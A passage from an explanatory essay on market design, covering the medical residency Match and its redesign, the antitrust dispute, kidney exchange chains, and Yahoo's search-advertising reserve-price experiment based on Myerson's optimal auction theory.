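| Sheffield | No | No |
| Cambridge | No | Yes |
| London Hospital | No | Yes |

Newcastle multiplied the rankings that each doctor and hospital gave each other and filled jobs in order of the product, lowest first. A doctor and a hospital that ranked each other fourth scored 16, so the hospital might instead get its fifteenth choice, who had ranked it first, for a score of 15. The hospital and the doctor it had ranked fourth would both have done better to make a deal in advance.

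Two exceptions, Cambridge and the London Hospital, kept unstable systems for years. They were the smallest markets, and each placed only one medical school's graduates in its own teaching hospitals. Another exception was a stable clearinghouse for trainee lawyers in British Columbia, which closed in 1996 (Roth, *Game Theory as a Tool for Market Design*, 1999).

Eight cases can't rule out other differences between the regions, so John Kagel and Roth compared the Newcastle and Edinburgh algorithms in a laboratory. Each market had 12 subjects, half playing firms and half workers, who earned between $4 and $16 for a match. Matching one period early cost each partner $1, and two periods early cost $2. The subjects first played ten markets without a clearinghouse and learned to match early, at a total cost of around $8 per market. In the next 15 markets, one of the two algorithms matched anyone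 still unmatched in the last period. At first neither algorithm made much difference. By the last five markets, early matching had fallen under the Edinburgh algorithm but not under the Newcastle one.

The experiment was tiny compared with a national labour market, but the two groups differed only in the algorithm they used. Together with the British record, it is good evidence that stability helps a clearinghouse survive. It also shows that people need time to learn that they can trust one.

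### Couples and linked jobs

By the 1990s the American market no longer fitted the simple model. About 1,000 applicants a year were in couples who wanted two jobs in the same place. Others needed a first-year job to go with a second-year one, some hospital programmes wanted an even number of residents, and some passed their unfilled places to another programme.

Until 1983, the Match handled couples badly. Each couple named a leading member, who was matched to a job in the usual way, and the algorithm then looked for a job nearby for the other. One might get a first choice in Boston and the other a job there that neither wanted, even though two hospitals in New York would have hired one each. Many couples arranged jobs outside the Match instead. After 1983, couples could rank pairs of jobs.

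Ranking pairs helped, but with couples in the market a stable matching may not exist. Suppose City and Mercy have one place each. Gina and Hal are a couple who will move only if she gets City and he gets Mercy. Ivy is single and prefers City to Mercy. City prefers Gina to Ivy, and Mercy prefers Ivy to Hal. Every possibility breaks down:

- If the couple get both jobs, Ivy has none, and she and Mercy would rather have each other.
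- If Ivy gets Mercy, City is empty, and she and City would both rather she moved there.
- If Ivy gets City, Mercy is empty. The couple want both jobs, City prefers Gina to Ivy, and Mercy would rather have Hal than nobody.
- If nobody gets a job, Ivy and either hospital would break away.

Roth had published such an example in 1984. With couples and linked jobs, every positive conclusion of the four theorems has counterexamples. Only the negative result still holds, which is that no stable algorithm can make honest reporting the best strategy for everyone.

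### Designing the new algorithm by simulation

In 1995 the NRMP's board hired Roth to design a new algorithm. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, his paper with Elliott Peranson, reports that many students believed the Match favoured hospitals and were discussing how to game it. Student groups and Ralph Nader's organisation Public Citizen wanted the algorithm changed. No theorem covered the actual market, so Roth and Peranson, whose company ran matching services, tested their design on the rankings that applicants and hospitals had submitted in earlier years.

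Ordinary deferred acceptance fails with couples because a hospital may reject a doctor it later wants. Suppose Hal and Gina are a couple applying to Mercy and City. Mercy rejects Ivy to hold Hal's application, but then City rejects Gina. The couple move on to their next pair of jobs, so Hal withdraws from Mercy, which would now prefer to have kept Ivy. The new algorithm lists hospitals that have lost a doctor through such a withdrawal and checks whether any earlier applicant would now want the place. If so, that applicant starts again from the top of her list. The algorithm repairs one instability at a time until none remain.

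This could in principle go on forever, and when couples take part, the result can depend on the order in which the algorithm processes applicants. Roth and Peranson tried different orders on data from 1993 to 1995. The order affected about one applicant in 10,000, with no pattern in who gained. They chose to process single applicants before couples because the algorithm looped least often that way. The algorithm found a stable matching every time.

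They then compared having applicants propose with having hospitals propose:

| | 1987 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20,071 | 20,916 | 22,353 | 22,937 | 24,749 |
| Of these, in couples | 694 | 854 | 892 | 998 | 1,008 |
| Got a different result | 20 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 21 |
| Did better when applicants proposed | 12 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Did better when hospitals proposed | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

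Over the five years, the choice of which side proposes, which had caused so much anger, affected 91 of about 111,000 applicants. Some of them did worse when applicants proposed, which the second theorem rules out in the simple model. This can happen when someone gets a better second-year job and then needs a first-year job to go with it, which pushes another applicant out.

Testing every possible lie would have taken far too much computing, so Roth and Peranson cut every applicant's list off just above the job they had received and saw who did better. They restored the lists of those who did not, and repeated this until the group with shortened lists stopped shrinking. This gives an upper limit on how many applicants could gain by shortening their lists. In the simple model, any gain from lying can also be had by shortening a list. The limit was 11 to 22 applicants a year (about one in a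 thousand) under the old algorithm and 0 to 9 under the new one. Applicants could not know whether they were among these few, so the NRMP could safely advise them to rank honestly.

The board adopted the applicant-proposing version in May 1997, and the first match using it took place in March 1998. Hospitals offered little opposition because the simulations had shown that they had little to lose. Roth (2026) reports in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency* that the Match still uses the algorithm.

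Not all applicants take the advice. In 2018 Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students who had just been through the Match a similar task with money at stake, and 23 per cent misreported their preferences.

### Why so few people are affected

Roth and Peranson's results could have meant that doctors and hospitals were already gaming the system, since their submitted rankings would then make it look as though there was little left to gain. To rule this out, Roth and Peranson simulated simple markets in which they drew everyone's true preferences at random and therefore knew them.

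When 500 simulated workers each ranked 500 firms, over 90 per cent of the workers got different jobs in different stable matchings. But real doctors rank only places that interviewed them, and most rank fewer than 15. With lists of 15 and more than 10,000 workers, the share fell below 0.1 per cent, about the same as in the real data. When most doctors agree on which hospitals are best, the share is small in a market of any size.

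A chain of rejections shows why short lists have this effect. In the earlier example, City could start from the matching that is best for doctors and reject Dora, hoping for someone better. Dora then applies to Mercy, which drops Eric for her. Eric applies to City, which prefers him to Dora, so the chain returns to its start and City gains. In a large market with short lists, such a chain usually ends before it returns, at a hospital with a free place or with a doctor who has no hospitals left on her list, and City gets nobody in Dora's place. Two stable matchings can differ only where such a chain returns to its start.

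Nicole Immorlica and Mohammad Mahdian later proved in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability* (2005) that, with short random lists on one side, the share of people with more than one possible stable partner shrinks towards zero as the market grows. Fuhito Kojima and Parag Pathak extended the result in 2009 to hospitals with several places, and showed that hospitals also have little to gain by lying. Itai Ashlagi, Yash Kanoria and Jacob Leshno found in 2017 that most people also have only one stable partner when one side outnumbers the other, even when the random lists are complete. Roth and Peranson had simulated the special case of equal numbers of firms and workers.

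Kojima, Pathak and Roth proved in 2013 that a large market with couples very probably has a stable matching if the number of couples grows much more slowly than the market. In practice, the number of couples has grown faster than the market, and their members rose from 3.5 per cent of applicants in 1987 to 5.2 per cent in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on the 1,258 couples reported in NRMP's *2026 Match by the Number* (2026) and the 48,050 applicants with rankings reported in AMA's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026). Ashlagi, Mark Braverman and Avinatan Hassidim showed in 2014 that when couples remain a fixed share of a growing market, the chance that no stable matching exists can persist. The theorems make the algorithm's success less surprising but do not guarantee it.

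### The antitrust dispute

Compared with the chaos of the 1940s, the Match mostly benefits both sides, because doctors and hospitals can choose later and with better information. Critics say hospitals also use it to keep residents' pay down, which would benefit hospitals at the residents' expense.

In May 2002 a group of residents led by Paul Jung brought a class action against the NRMP, several teaching hospitals and other medical organisations. They argued that the Match replaced bargaining over pay with compulsory assignment. A federal court let most of the case go ahead in February 2004. In April Congress added an antitrust exemption for residency matching to an unrelated pensions bill, without holding hearings, and the court dismissed the case in August. The exemption also keeps evidence about participation in the Match out of other antitrust cases.

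The House Judiciary Committee reopened the question of the Match's antitrust exemption in 2025. At a hearing that May, some witnesses blamed the Match for low pay and others warned of disorder without it, according to AAMC's *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*. The committee's staff opposed the exemption in *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), which points out that residents earn $66,712 a year on average, about half the median for nurse practitioners, and that over 95 per cent of hospitals pay all new residents the same. Applicants must accept the job the Match gives them, and those who back out can be barred from the Match for one to three years, or permanently, so they have little power to negotiate.

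NRMP (2025) defended the Match in an open letter, saying that it neither sets pay nor forbids negotiation, and that the exemption does not allow hospitals to fix salaries. The letter argues that pay is low because the government funds a limited number of positions and more people want them than can get them.

Low and uniform pay is consistent with both explanations. In 2006 Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin, who also advised SpectrumCo, published a model in which employers set one salary for a job before a match takes place. In the model, pay is lower and more uniform than if employers made individual offers. But in 2003 Muriel Niederle and Roth had found that pay for medical fellowships, the specialist training that follows residency, was about the same in specialties that used a match and those that did not. This is more direct evidence than a comparison with nurse practitioners, though Roth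 was defending a system he had helped to design, and fellowships may differ from first jobs.

The committee's other main charge, that the Match worsens the doctor shortage, is weaker. The committee counts at least 9,426 people who registered in 2025 and did not get a place. But 52,498 people had registered for 43,237 places, so at least 9,261 would have gone without one under any system. Only more places would change that, and the Match does not control the number of places.

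The exemption is still in force. A House bill to repeal it dates from April 2025, and Senator Mike Lee introduced another in April 2026 (Perlman, 2026, *Bill Floated To Nix Medical Residency Antitrust Exemption*). The bill tracker PRIA lists Lee's bill only as introduced. The newest lawsuits are about applications, which come before the Match. In a proposed class action, a doctor accuses the Association of American Medical Colleges of using a monopoly to overcharge for its application service (Law360, *AAMC Gouges Med Residency Applicants, Antitrust Suit Says*). Roth links such disputes to electronic applications, which have overloaded the stage before the Match.

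### Kidney exchange

A healthy person can live with one kidney, so patients with kidney failure often have a relative or friend willing to give them one. Many of these donors are incompatible. A type O kidney suits patients of any blood type, an A kidney suits A and AB patients, a B kidney suits B and AB patients, and an AB kidney suits only AB patients. A patient may also have antibodies that would attack a particular donor's kidney. Two incompatible pairs can sometimes solve the problem by swapping donors.

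By 2004 American hospitals had arranged only a few such swaps. That year Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed an organised system in *Kidney Exchange*. They adapted top trading cycles, an older method for trading houses without money. Each patient points to the donor whose kidney they most want, and each donor points to their own patient. Following the arrows eventually leads back to someone already visited, which completes a cycle. Each patient in the cycle gets the kidney they pointed to, and the remaining patients and donors repeat the process. Patients could also trade their donor's kidney for priority on the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors. With suitable rules for these trades, no patient could gain by misreporting which kidneys they preferred.

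The cycles could be any length, which surgeons could not accept. No contract can force a donor to give up a kidney, and a donor whose own patient has already received one might back out. The next patient would then have no kidney, and their own donor might already have given one. All the operations in a cycle therefore have to happen at once. Each pair needs two operating rooms and two surgical teams, so a cycle of seven pairs would need 14 of each.

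Roth, Sönmez and Ünver responded in 2005 with a design that allowed only swaps between two pairs. They also dropped the detailed rankings, because American surgeons considered compatible kidneys from living donors about equally good. Working with the transplant surgeon Francis Delmonico and others, they helped to start an exchange in New England. They soon found that the limit of two pairs was costly. Suppose the pool contains three pairs, and the first patient has antibodies against their own donor:

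| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | O |
| 2 | O | B |
| 3 | B | A |

Only pairs 1 and 3 can swap directly, which gives two transplants. In a cycle of three, the O kidney goes to patient 2, the B kidney to patient 3 and the A kidney to patient 1, so all three patients get a transplant. In 2007 the three economists showed that allowing cycles of three captures most of the possible gain, and that in a large pool cycles longer than four should add nothing.

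Chains could avoid the limit. A chain starts with a donor who has no particular patient in mind and gives a kidney to the patient in the first pair. That patient's donor gives to the second pair, and so on. If somebody backs out, the next pair misses out on a kidney but still has its own donor and can try again later, so the operations don't have to be simultaneous. In 2009, the surgeon Michael Rees and colleagues reported a chain that had produced ten transplants over eight months.

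Long chains help much more in real kidney exchanges than the theory of large pools had suggested. In that theory, short cycles would already find nearly every possible match, so chains would add little. The model assumed the wrong mix of patients, and the error came to light only through data from working exchanges. The real pools contained many patients whose antibodies ruled out almost every donor, and short cycles rarely reached them. Ashlagi, David Gamarnik, Rees and Roth showed why chains help so much in such a pool in *The Need for (Long) Chains in Kidney Exchange* (2012).

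That mix arises partly because hospitals keep their easy-to-match pairs out of national exchanges. Suppose a hospital has two pairs who can swap with each other. If it enrols both in a national exchange, the exchange might match one of them with a pair from elsewhere and leave the other unmatched. The hospital can avoid that risk by doing the swap itself and enrolling only the pairs it cannot match. But if each of its two pairs could have swapped with a different pair elsewhere, four patients would have received kidneys instead of two.

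The designers had made it safe for patients to be honest, but hospitals had become the important players. Ashlagi and Roth analysed the problem in theory, and Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues measured it in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019). Agarwal's team found that hospitals arranged most exchange transplants internally, and estimated that fixing the market's failures could increase the number of these transplants by at least a quarter. They suggest, as one remedy, giving hospitals points for the pairs they enrol, with more points for pairs that make more transplants possible.

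American surgeons transplanted nearly 28,000 kidneys in 2024, about 6,400 of them from living donors. Exchanges now account for more than a thousand transplants a year, while about 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney.

Almost all of this gain is shared. Both patients in a swap get a kidney they could not have had from their own donor, and people on the waiting list face less competition. The main exception is the part of the 2004 proposal that let patients trade a donor's kidney for priority on the waiting list. Type O patients would have used it most, because they are the hardest to find a donor for, and they would have moved ahead of type O patients who had no donor to offer.

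## Setting reserve prices in Yahoo's search advertising auctions

In 2008 Yahoo ran a large experiment to test the formula for the best reserve price derived in *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson 1981). A search engine holds an auction almost every time someone types in a query, so it can change the rules for some auctions and compare them with the rest. When a government sells a spectrum licence once, nobody can find out what the same licence would have fetched under other rules.

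### From first-price bidding to the generalized second-price auction

Internet advertising began in 1994 with individually negotiated contracts. Advertisers paid a flat fee to show an advertisement a fixed number of times, and usually had to spend at least a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture and bought by Yahoo, began auctioning clicks. Advertisers bid on a search term, or keyword, and their ads appeared beside the search results, with the highest bidder's ad at the top. Each time someone clicked on an ad, the advertiser paid what it had bid.

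*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) shows why bids in these first-price auctions never settled. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are travel agents bidding on "Hawaii". A click is worth $10 to Ann, $4 to Ben and $2 to Carl. The page has two positions, which get 200 and 100 clicks an hour. Ben bids $2.01 to beat Carl, and Ann bids $2.02 to take the top position. Ben then bids $2.03, Ann bids $2.04, and so on. At about $3, Ben does better by dropping back to $2.01 and taking the second position. Ann then cuts her bid to $2.02, and the two start outbidding each other again.

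Advertisers soon left this work to software. Overture's own program raised a client's bid one cent at a time to the client's maximum, then dropped it to just above the next bid. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, examined a year of bids from 1,000 of Overture's top keywords, starting in June 2002. On most keywords, most of the time, bids rose slowly and then fell suddenly in a sawtooth pattern. When two advertisers competed this way, the one that valued clicks more held the top position only half the time.

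A fast program could also hold prices down. If Ann's software can respond to any bid immediately and Ben changes his bid by hand once a day, Ben gains nothing by bidding above $2.01. Overture then gets about $2 a click, even if a click is worth far more to both of them.

Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned if it had used the VCG rule, which charges each winner for the loss it causes the other bidders, and everyone had bid honestly. Revenue would have been at least 7 per cent higher on keywords with at least ten bidders, but about a third lower on average across all keywords, most of which had fewer bidders. As in New Zealand's spectrum sales, second-price rules worked well for the seller only where there was enough competition.

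Google launched a different auction in February 2002. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) names Eric Veach, a computer engineer, as its main architect. Google's designers had noticed that an advertiser never wants to pay more than a cent above the next bid, so they made the system charge that amount. In this generalized second-price auction (GSP), each advertiser pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser ranked just below. Overture soon copied it. In 2005 the GSP brought in over 98 per cent of Google's $6.14 billion in revenue.

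Google also multiplied each bid by a quality score, based mainly on how likely people were to click on the ad. Suppose one ad has a score of 2 and a bid of $3, and another has a score of 1 and a bid of $5. The first ad ranks higher, with 6 points against 5, and its owner pays $2.50 a click, the least that would keep it above the second.

### Why honest bidding is not an equilibrium

Google's advertising material cited Vickrey and credited the auction to "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory". GSP is the same as Vickrey's second-price auction when the page has only one position, but with two positions, advertisers can gain by bidding less than a click is worth to them.

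Suppose the top position on the "Hawaii" page gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 199. If all three bid honestly, Ann gets the top position, pays Ben's $4 a click, and gains $6 × 200 = $1,200 an hour. If she bids $3 instead, she drops to second place, pays Carl's $2 a click, and gains $8 × 199 = $1,592, because she loses only one click and halves her price. If the second position got only 100 clicks, she would gain just $800 there and would do better bidding honestly. Ann therefore needs to know how clicks fall from one position to the next and what the others are bidding. Under the VCG rule, she would not need to know either.

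The theory of GSP came after the auction was earning billions. Edelman and colleagues and, independently, Hal Varian found that it has an equilibrium in which everyone pays what they would pay under VCG. In the example, Ben bids $2.01 and Carl bids $2. Ann pays $2.01 × 200 = $402 for the top position. This equals the loss she causes the others, since Ben loses one click worth $4 and Carl loses 199 clicks worth $2 each. Ben has no reason to bid for the top, because he gains $398 in either position at these prices. In GSP's other equilibria where no advertiser would want to trade places with the one above, the search engine earns at least as much.

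This result assumes that bids settle. When Edelman and Ostrovsky checked ten keywords on Google and Yahoo every seven minutes in spring 2005, the top ad typically changed after 14 minutes, so many advertisers were still reacting to one another. But Varian found that the equilibria fitted Google's price data reasonably well.

Veach had devised a truthful auction for clicks a few months after the launch, and Varian recognised it as VCG. Google shelved it in 2002 because its engineers were busy with the existing auction's rapid growth, VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and revenue would have fallen until advertisers learned to raise their bids.

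### Myerson's optimal reserve price

Suppose a seller faces one buyer whose value is unknown. Let F(v) be the probability that the value is v or less, and f(v) the density of values at v. At a price of r, the seller makes a sale with probability 1 − F(r). Raising the price by a small amount d brings in d more whenever the buyer still buys. But with probability f(r) × d, the buyer's value lies between the old price and the new one, and the seller loses a sale worth r. At the best price the gain and the loss balance, so 1 − F(r) = r × f(r), which is the same as

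r − (1 − F(r))/f(r) = 0.

Myerson proved that the same equation gives the best reserve price for any number of bidders. The proof uses the formula behind revenue equivalence, by which a bidder's expected gain is the area under P, the chance of winning, over all lower values. Suppose the seller lets bidders with values close to v win slightly more often. Each extra win creates value v, which the seller can charge for. But everyone with a higher value could bid as if theirs were v, so the seller has to leave all of them a little more profit. For each bidder at v, the cost of doing so is (1 − F(v))/f(v). The seller's net gain is therefore

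v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

which economists call the bidder's virtual value. The seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, as long as a bidder with the lowest possible value gains nothing. The best auction therefore sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keeps the item if every virtual value is negative.

When all values come from the same distribution, and virtual values rise with actual ones, the bidder with the highest value also has the highest virtual value. No mechanism then earns more on average than a second-price auction with the right reserve. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(v) = v and f(v) = 1. The virtual value is v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1, which is zero at v = 0.5, so the reserve should be 0.5.

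If bidders differ, the best auction treats them differently. Suppose Ann's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $120, and Ben's anywhere from $0 to $80. For a value of v, Ann's virtual value is 2v − 120 and Ben's is 2v − 80. If Ann's value is $90 and Ben's is $75, their virtual values are 60 and 70, so Ben should win even though Ann values the item more. This handicap discourages Ann from bidding as if her value were low. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (Bulow and Roberts, 1989) showed that this is essentially the same problem a monopolist faces when charging different prices to different groups of customers.

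The formula also assumes that bidders' values are independent. Myerson gives an example with two bidders whose values are each 10 or 100, and are the same two-thirds of the time. The best auction for the seller then leaves the bidders no profit on average, but it must sometimes charge a losing bidder 30 and at other times pay both bidders, terms that few advertisers would accept.

To use the formula, a seller must know the distribution of bidders' values, which cannot be derived from a theorem. If the seller gets the distribution wrong, honest bidding remains just as safe in Myerson's auction with private values, but the error can cost the seller money. Myerson repeated the usual warning of "garbage-in, garbage-out".

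### Why a reserve matters more with several positions

The best reserve price is the same for any number of bidders, and Edelman and Schwarz showed in *Optimal Auction Design in a Multi-unit Environment* that this also holds for search advertising. But the reserve raises revenue more when there are few bidders. Suppose two bidders want one item, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a reserve, the seller gets the lower value, which averages 0.33. With a reserve of 0.5, there is a 50% chance that exactly one bidder's value is above the reserve, and that bidder pays 0.5. There is a 25% chance that both values are above it, and the winner then pays 0.67 on average. The seller therefore earns an average of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.42. With six bidders, the reserve adds little revenue because at least two values are usually above it.

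In *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009) analysed a search page where each position gets 70 per cent as many clicks as the one above. Suppose the top position gets one click and the second gets 0.7. Without a reserve, two bidders each get at least 0.7 clicks for nothing and compete only for the other 0.3. Those bring in an average of 0.33 a click, so revenue is 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.10. With a reserve of 0.5, each bidder takes part half the time and pays 0.5 a click for the first 0.7 clicks, which brings in 0.35 from the two of them. The other 0.3 clicks bring in an average of 0.42 each, as a single item with that reserve would, and add 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.125. Total revenue rises from 0.10 to 0.475.

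| | No reserve | Reserve of 0.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, two bidders | 0.333 | 0.417 | 25% |
| One item, six bidders | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.3% |
| Search page, two bidders | 0.100 | 0.475 | 375% |
| Search page, six bidders | 0.812 | 1.176 | 45% |

### The experiment

Yahoo's search advertising business charged the same minimum price per click on every keyword, which was 1 cent in 1998, 5 cents in 2001 and 10 cents from 2003. It set these prices by trial and error, without using theory.

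Earlier research gave reasons to doubt that higher reserves would help. Studies of other auctions had found that sellers set reserves far below the theoretical optimum, which suggested that reserves might not matter much. Bulow and Klemperer had also proved in 1996 that, in a simple single-item auction, attracting one more bidder is worth more than setting the optimal reserve. Yahoo could therefore lose money if high reserves drove advertisers away.

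Ostrovsky, an economist at Stanford, and Schwarz, who worked at Yahoo's research laboratory, describe how the company chose the new prices. Yahoo selected 461,648 keywords, leaving out those with too few bidders or searches to give reliable estimates. For each keyword, it calculated three averages over several weeks: the number of bidders, the size of their bids and the spread of those bids. It ignored the highest bid in each auction, because any high enough bid has the same result and so is weak evidence of the bidder's value.

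Yahoo then used the bids to estimate how much advertisers valued a click. It assumed that the values for each keyword followed a lognormal distribution, in which most values are fairly low and a few are very high. For many possible distributions and numbers of bidders, it drew several hundred sets of values and calculated what advertisers with those values would bid in the equilibrium that Edelman and colleagues had found. It chose the distribution and number of bidders whose simulated bids best matched the real ones. Yahoo had to estimate the number of bidders because advertisers who valued a click at less than 10 cents could not bid and were missing from the data.

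Myerson's formula then gave the best reserve for each keyword:

| Share of keywords with a lower optimum | Estimated best reserve |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 cents |
| 25% | 12 cents |
| 50% | 20 cents |
| 75% | 37 cents |
| 90% | 72 cents |

For most keywords, Yahoo moved the reserve price 40, 50 or 60 per cent of the way from 10 cents to the estimated optimum, choosing the percentage at random. A keyword with an optimum of 20 cents might get a reserve of 15 cents. Simulations suggested that stopping short of the optimum would sacrifice little revenue. For a typical keyword with six bidders and an optimum of 37 cents, the old 10-cent reserve earned 86 per cent of the best possible revenue, and a reserve halfway to the optimum earned 96 per cent. Setting the reserve too high by the same amount could lose considerably more.

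The company also adjusted each ad's reserve price for its quality score, so ads that people were more likely to click had a lower reserve. This matched the company's usual pricing but departed from Myerson's formula.

Yahoo assigned the keywords at random, 438,632 to the new reserves and 23,016 to a control group that stayed at 10 cents. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared 30 days in May and June 2008, before the change, with 30 days in August, after it had taken full effect.

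### What happened to revenue

Pages showed almost one ad fewer on average, because the new reserves priced many advertisers out. Revenue per keyword rose by nearly 13 per cent relative to the control group, but this figure was unreliable because the number of searches changed enormously between the two periods, for instance when the basketball playoffs ended and the Beijing Olympics began. Removing a single keyword from the control group cut the increase to about 8 per cent. When Ostrovsky and Schwarz held each keyword's searches at their earlier level, the increase was 2.7 per cent, which was very unlikely to be due to chance.

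| Keywords | Share of revenue | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +2.7% |
| At least 10 searches a day | 81% | +3.3% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | 19% | –2.2% |
| Estimated optimum of 20 cents or more | 93% | +3.8% |
| Estimated optimum below 20 cents | 7% | –9.2% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | 14% | about +10% |
| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | 86% | about +2.5% |

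The theory predicts the difference between keywords with few and many advertisers. The losses came where the model fitted badly. Advertisers may not watch their bids closely on rarely searched keywords, which would make both the equilibrium and the estimates less accurate. Where the optimal reserve was close to 10 cents, Yahoo's quality adjustment may have caused the losses. If the reserve for a keyword rose from 10 to 12 cents, the minimum price for the most popular ads could still be below 10 cents, and those advertisers may have been willing to pay the most.

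These figures come from the 2009 working paper. The journal version, *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023), also concludes that revenue rose substantially. Yahoo's president, Sue Decker, told investors in 2008 that revenue per search had grown by 11 per cent in a year, and that the new reserves were probably the most important of several improvements behind the growth. The experiment is much better evidence, because its control group separates the effect of reserves from everything else Yahoo changed. But it was only one part of the company's reserve price project, so its results do not contradict Decker's figure.

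The 2.7 per cent gain is small compared with the simulated gains, but Ostrovsky and Schwarz estimate that applying it to the whole search advertising market would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The gain went to the auction's designer at the advertisers' expense. Some advertisers paid more per click, while others lost clicks they valued at more than 10 cents.

### Formula, data, engineers and experiments

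Advertisers in a generalized second-price (GSP) auction do not bid what a click is worth to them, so Yahoo needed the auction's equilibrium theory to estimate the distribution of their values from their bids. Myerson's formula then turned each distribution into a reserve price, which let Yahoo set a different reserve for each of several hundred thousand keywords.

The information about what advertisers will pay for a click on "Hawaii" came from Yahoo's records of real bids, which outsiders did not have, rather than from either theory. The lognormal shape was an assumption, chosen because it was workable and because the results did not seem to depend much on it. Yahoo's engineers put the new prices into a live system that already had its own ranking and quality rules, and Ostrovsky and Schwarz write that the project could not have happened without those engineers.

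Yahoo could also impose new prices on advertisers without anyone's permission, and keep a control group. This limited the risk of applying an untested theory and showed which keywords lost money, so Yahoo could correct their reserves. Theory alone would not have predicted the 9 per cent loss on cheap keywords, which probably came from the way the formula interacted with Yahoo's other rules.

The experiment compared reserves based on theory with the old 10-cent reserve. It had no group with reserves set by a simpler rule, such as a uniform 15 cents, so it cannot show how much of the gain required Myerson's formula. The formula probably helped mainly by pointing Yahoo to reserves well above 10 cents and to the keywords that warranted them. The reserves did not need to be very precise, since the experiment found no systematic difference between moving them 40, 50 or 60 per cent of the way from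 10 cents to the theoretical optimum.

### Display advertising and a missing constraint

Display ads are the banners and pictures on news sites and other web pages. While a page loads, an exchange takes milliseconds to auction an impression, which is the chance to show one ad to one visitor. *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets* (Choi and Mela, 2018) describes how a large American publisher tried reserve prices for the first time. The exchange used second-price auctions, so the textbook assumption was that advertisers would bid their true values, whatever the reserve.

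Choi and Mela ran twelve experiments in the second half of 2017. In each, they paired two similar kinds of ad space and randomly assigned one a reserve price calculated from the textbook model. Revenue rose by 32 per cent on average. The gain was far larger than Yahoo's, partly because the reserve started at zero, whereas Yahoo had already raised its reserve through years of trial and error.

But advertisers also raised their bids when the reserve went up, which they should not do if they are already bidding their true values. A higher reserve could lead an advertiser that was already spending its whole budget to raise or lower its bids, but its total spending would stay the same. Choi and Mela concluded that the results were instead consistent with some advertisers needing a minimum number of impressions to reach enough people. A reserve stops these advertisers from buying cheap impressions,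 so they have to bid more on others to reach their minimum.

Without a reserve, about 19 per cent of advertisers seemed to face this constraint, and they bid about 20 per cent more because of it. With the textbook reserves, the share rose to 32 per cent and the increase in their bids to 25 per cent. A high reserve would therefore lose the publisher fewer sales than the textbook model predicted, and the textbook reserves were 27 per cent too low. In the published version of the study, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, reserves raise revenue by 35 per cent, and allowing for the constraint adds another nine percentage points. In a final experiment, revenue tended to be highest close to the reserves calculated with the improved model.

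The improvement came from what Choi and Mela learned about how advertisers plan their campaigns, not from a better theorem about auctions. They changed prices, watched what advertisers did, and added this knowledge to the model.

Experiments can also mislead a seller who overlooks how the auction works. Suppose a publisher sets a reserve of $12 for Ann, who bids $10, and $5 for Ben, who bids $8. The publisher can pick the highest bidder first and then apply her reserve, so nobody wins. Or it can first remove everyone who bid below their own reserve, so Ben wins. Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii (2016), in *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices*, call the first kind of reserve lazy and the second eager. Publishers can test lazy reserves by comparing two groups of auctions, but the same comparison leads to wrong conclusions with eager reserves, because changing Ann's reserve also affects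 whether Ben wins.

### When software does the bidding

Few advertisers now choose each bid themselves. In display advertising, specialised companies called demand-side platforms calculate and submit bids for them, using data about the person who will see the ad. The only input Overture's 2002 program needed was the most its client would pay for a click. Today an advertiser often sets a budget and a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible at an average cost of $20 each, and software calculates the bid for every auction.

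In 2012 Google introduced an auction close to VCG for ads that match the text of a web page, and Varian and Harris report that this made it much simpler to optimise bids. An advertiser only has to state what a click is worth to it, and that figure stays the same when the page layout changes. But the proof that honest bidding is best under VCG assumes that the bidder is trying to maximise profit, which is not the goal of software set to meet an average cost.

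Suppose such software has a target average cost of $20 a sale, and can get 100 sales at $10 each from one keyword and 50 at $40 each from another. It buys all 150, because they cost $3,000 in total, or $20 a sale on average. Now suppose the search engine sets a reserve that raises the cost of sales from the first keyword to $20. Any sale from the second keyword would then push the average above the target, so the software stops bidding on that keyword. The search engine earns $1,000 more on the first keyword but loses some or all of the $2,000 it was earning on the second.

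Myerson's formula cannot account for this because it treats each auction separately and takes bidders' values as given. To set reserves for such bidders, a seller has to learn the goals and budgets their software uses, or measure how bids change across all its auctions at once.

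## Google as both auctioneer and rule-maker in advertising

When Yahoo raised its reserve prices, advertisers who disliked them could move to Google, but Google's advertisers had fewer alternatives. Google writes the rules of the auctions for ads beside its search results, runs those auctions and sees every bid. For ads on other companies' websites, it supplies the software publishers sell through, the exchange that holds the auction and a tool many advertisers use to bid.

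Two antitrust cases brought by the Justice Department and groups of states have made public how Google used these positions. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta in Washington ruled that Google had illegally kept monopolies in search and search text ads, mainly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. He treated ad prices as evidence of monopoly power but did not rule that any pricing formula was itself illegal. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia ruled against Google in the second case, about display ads.

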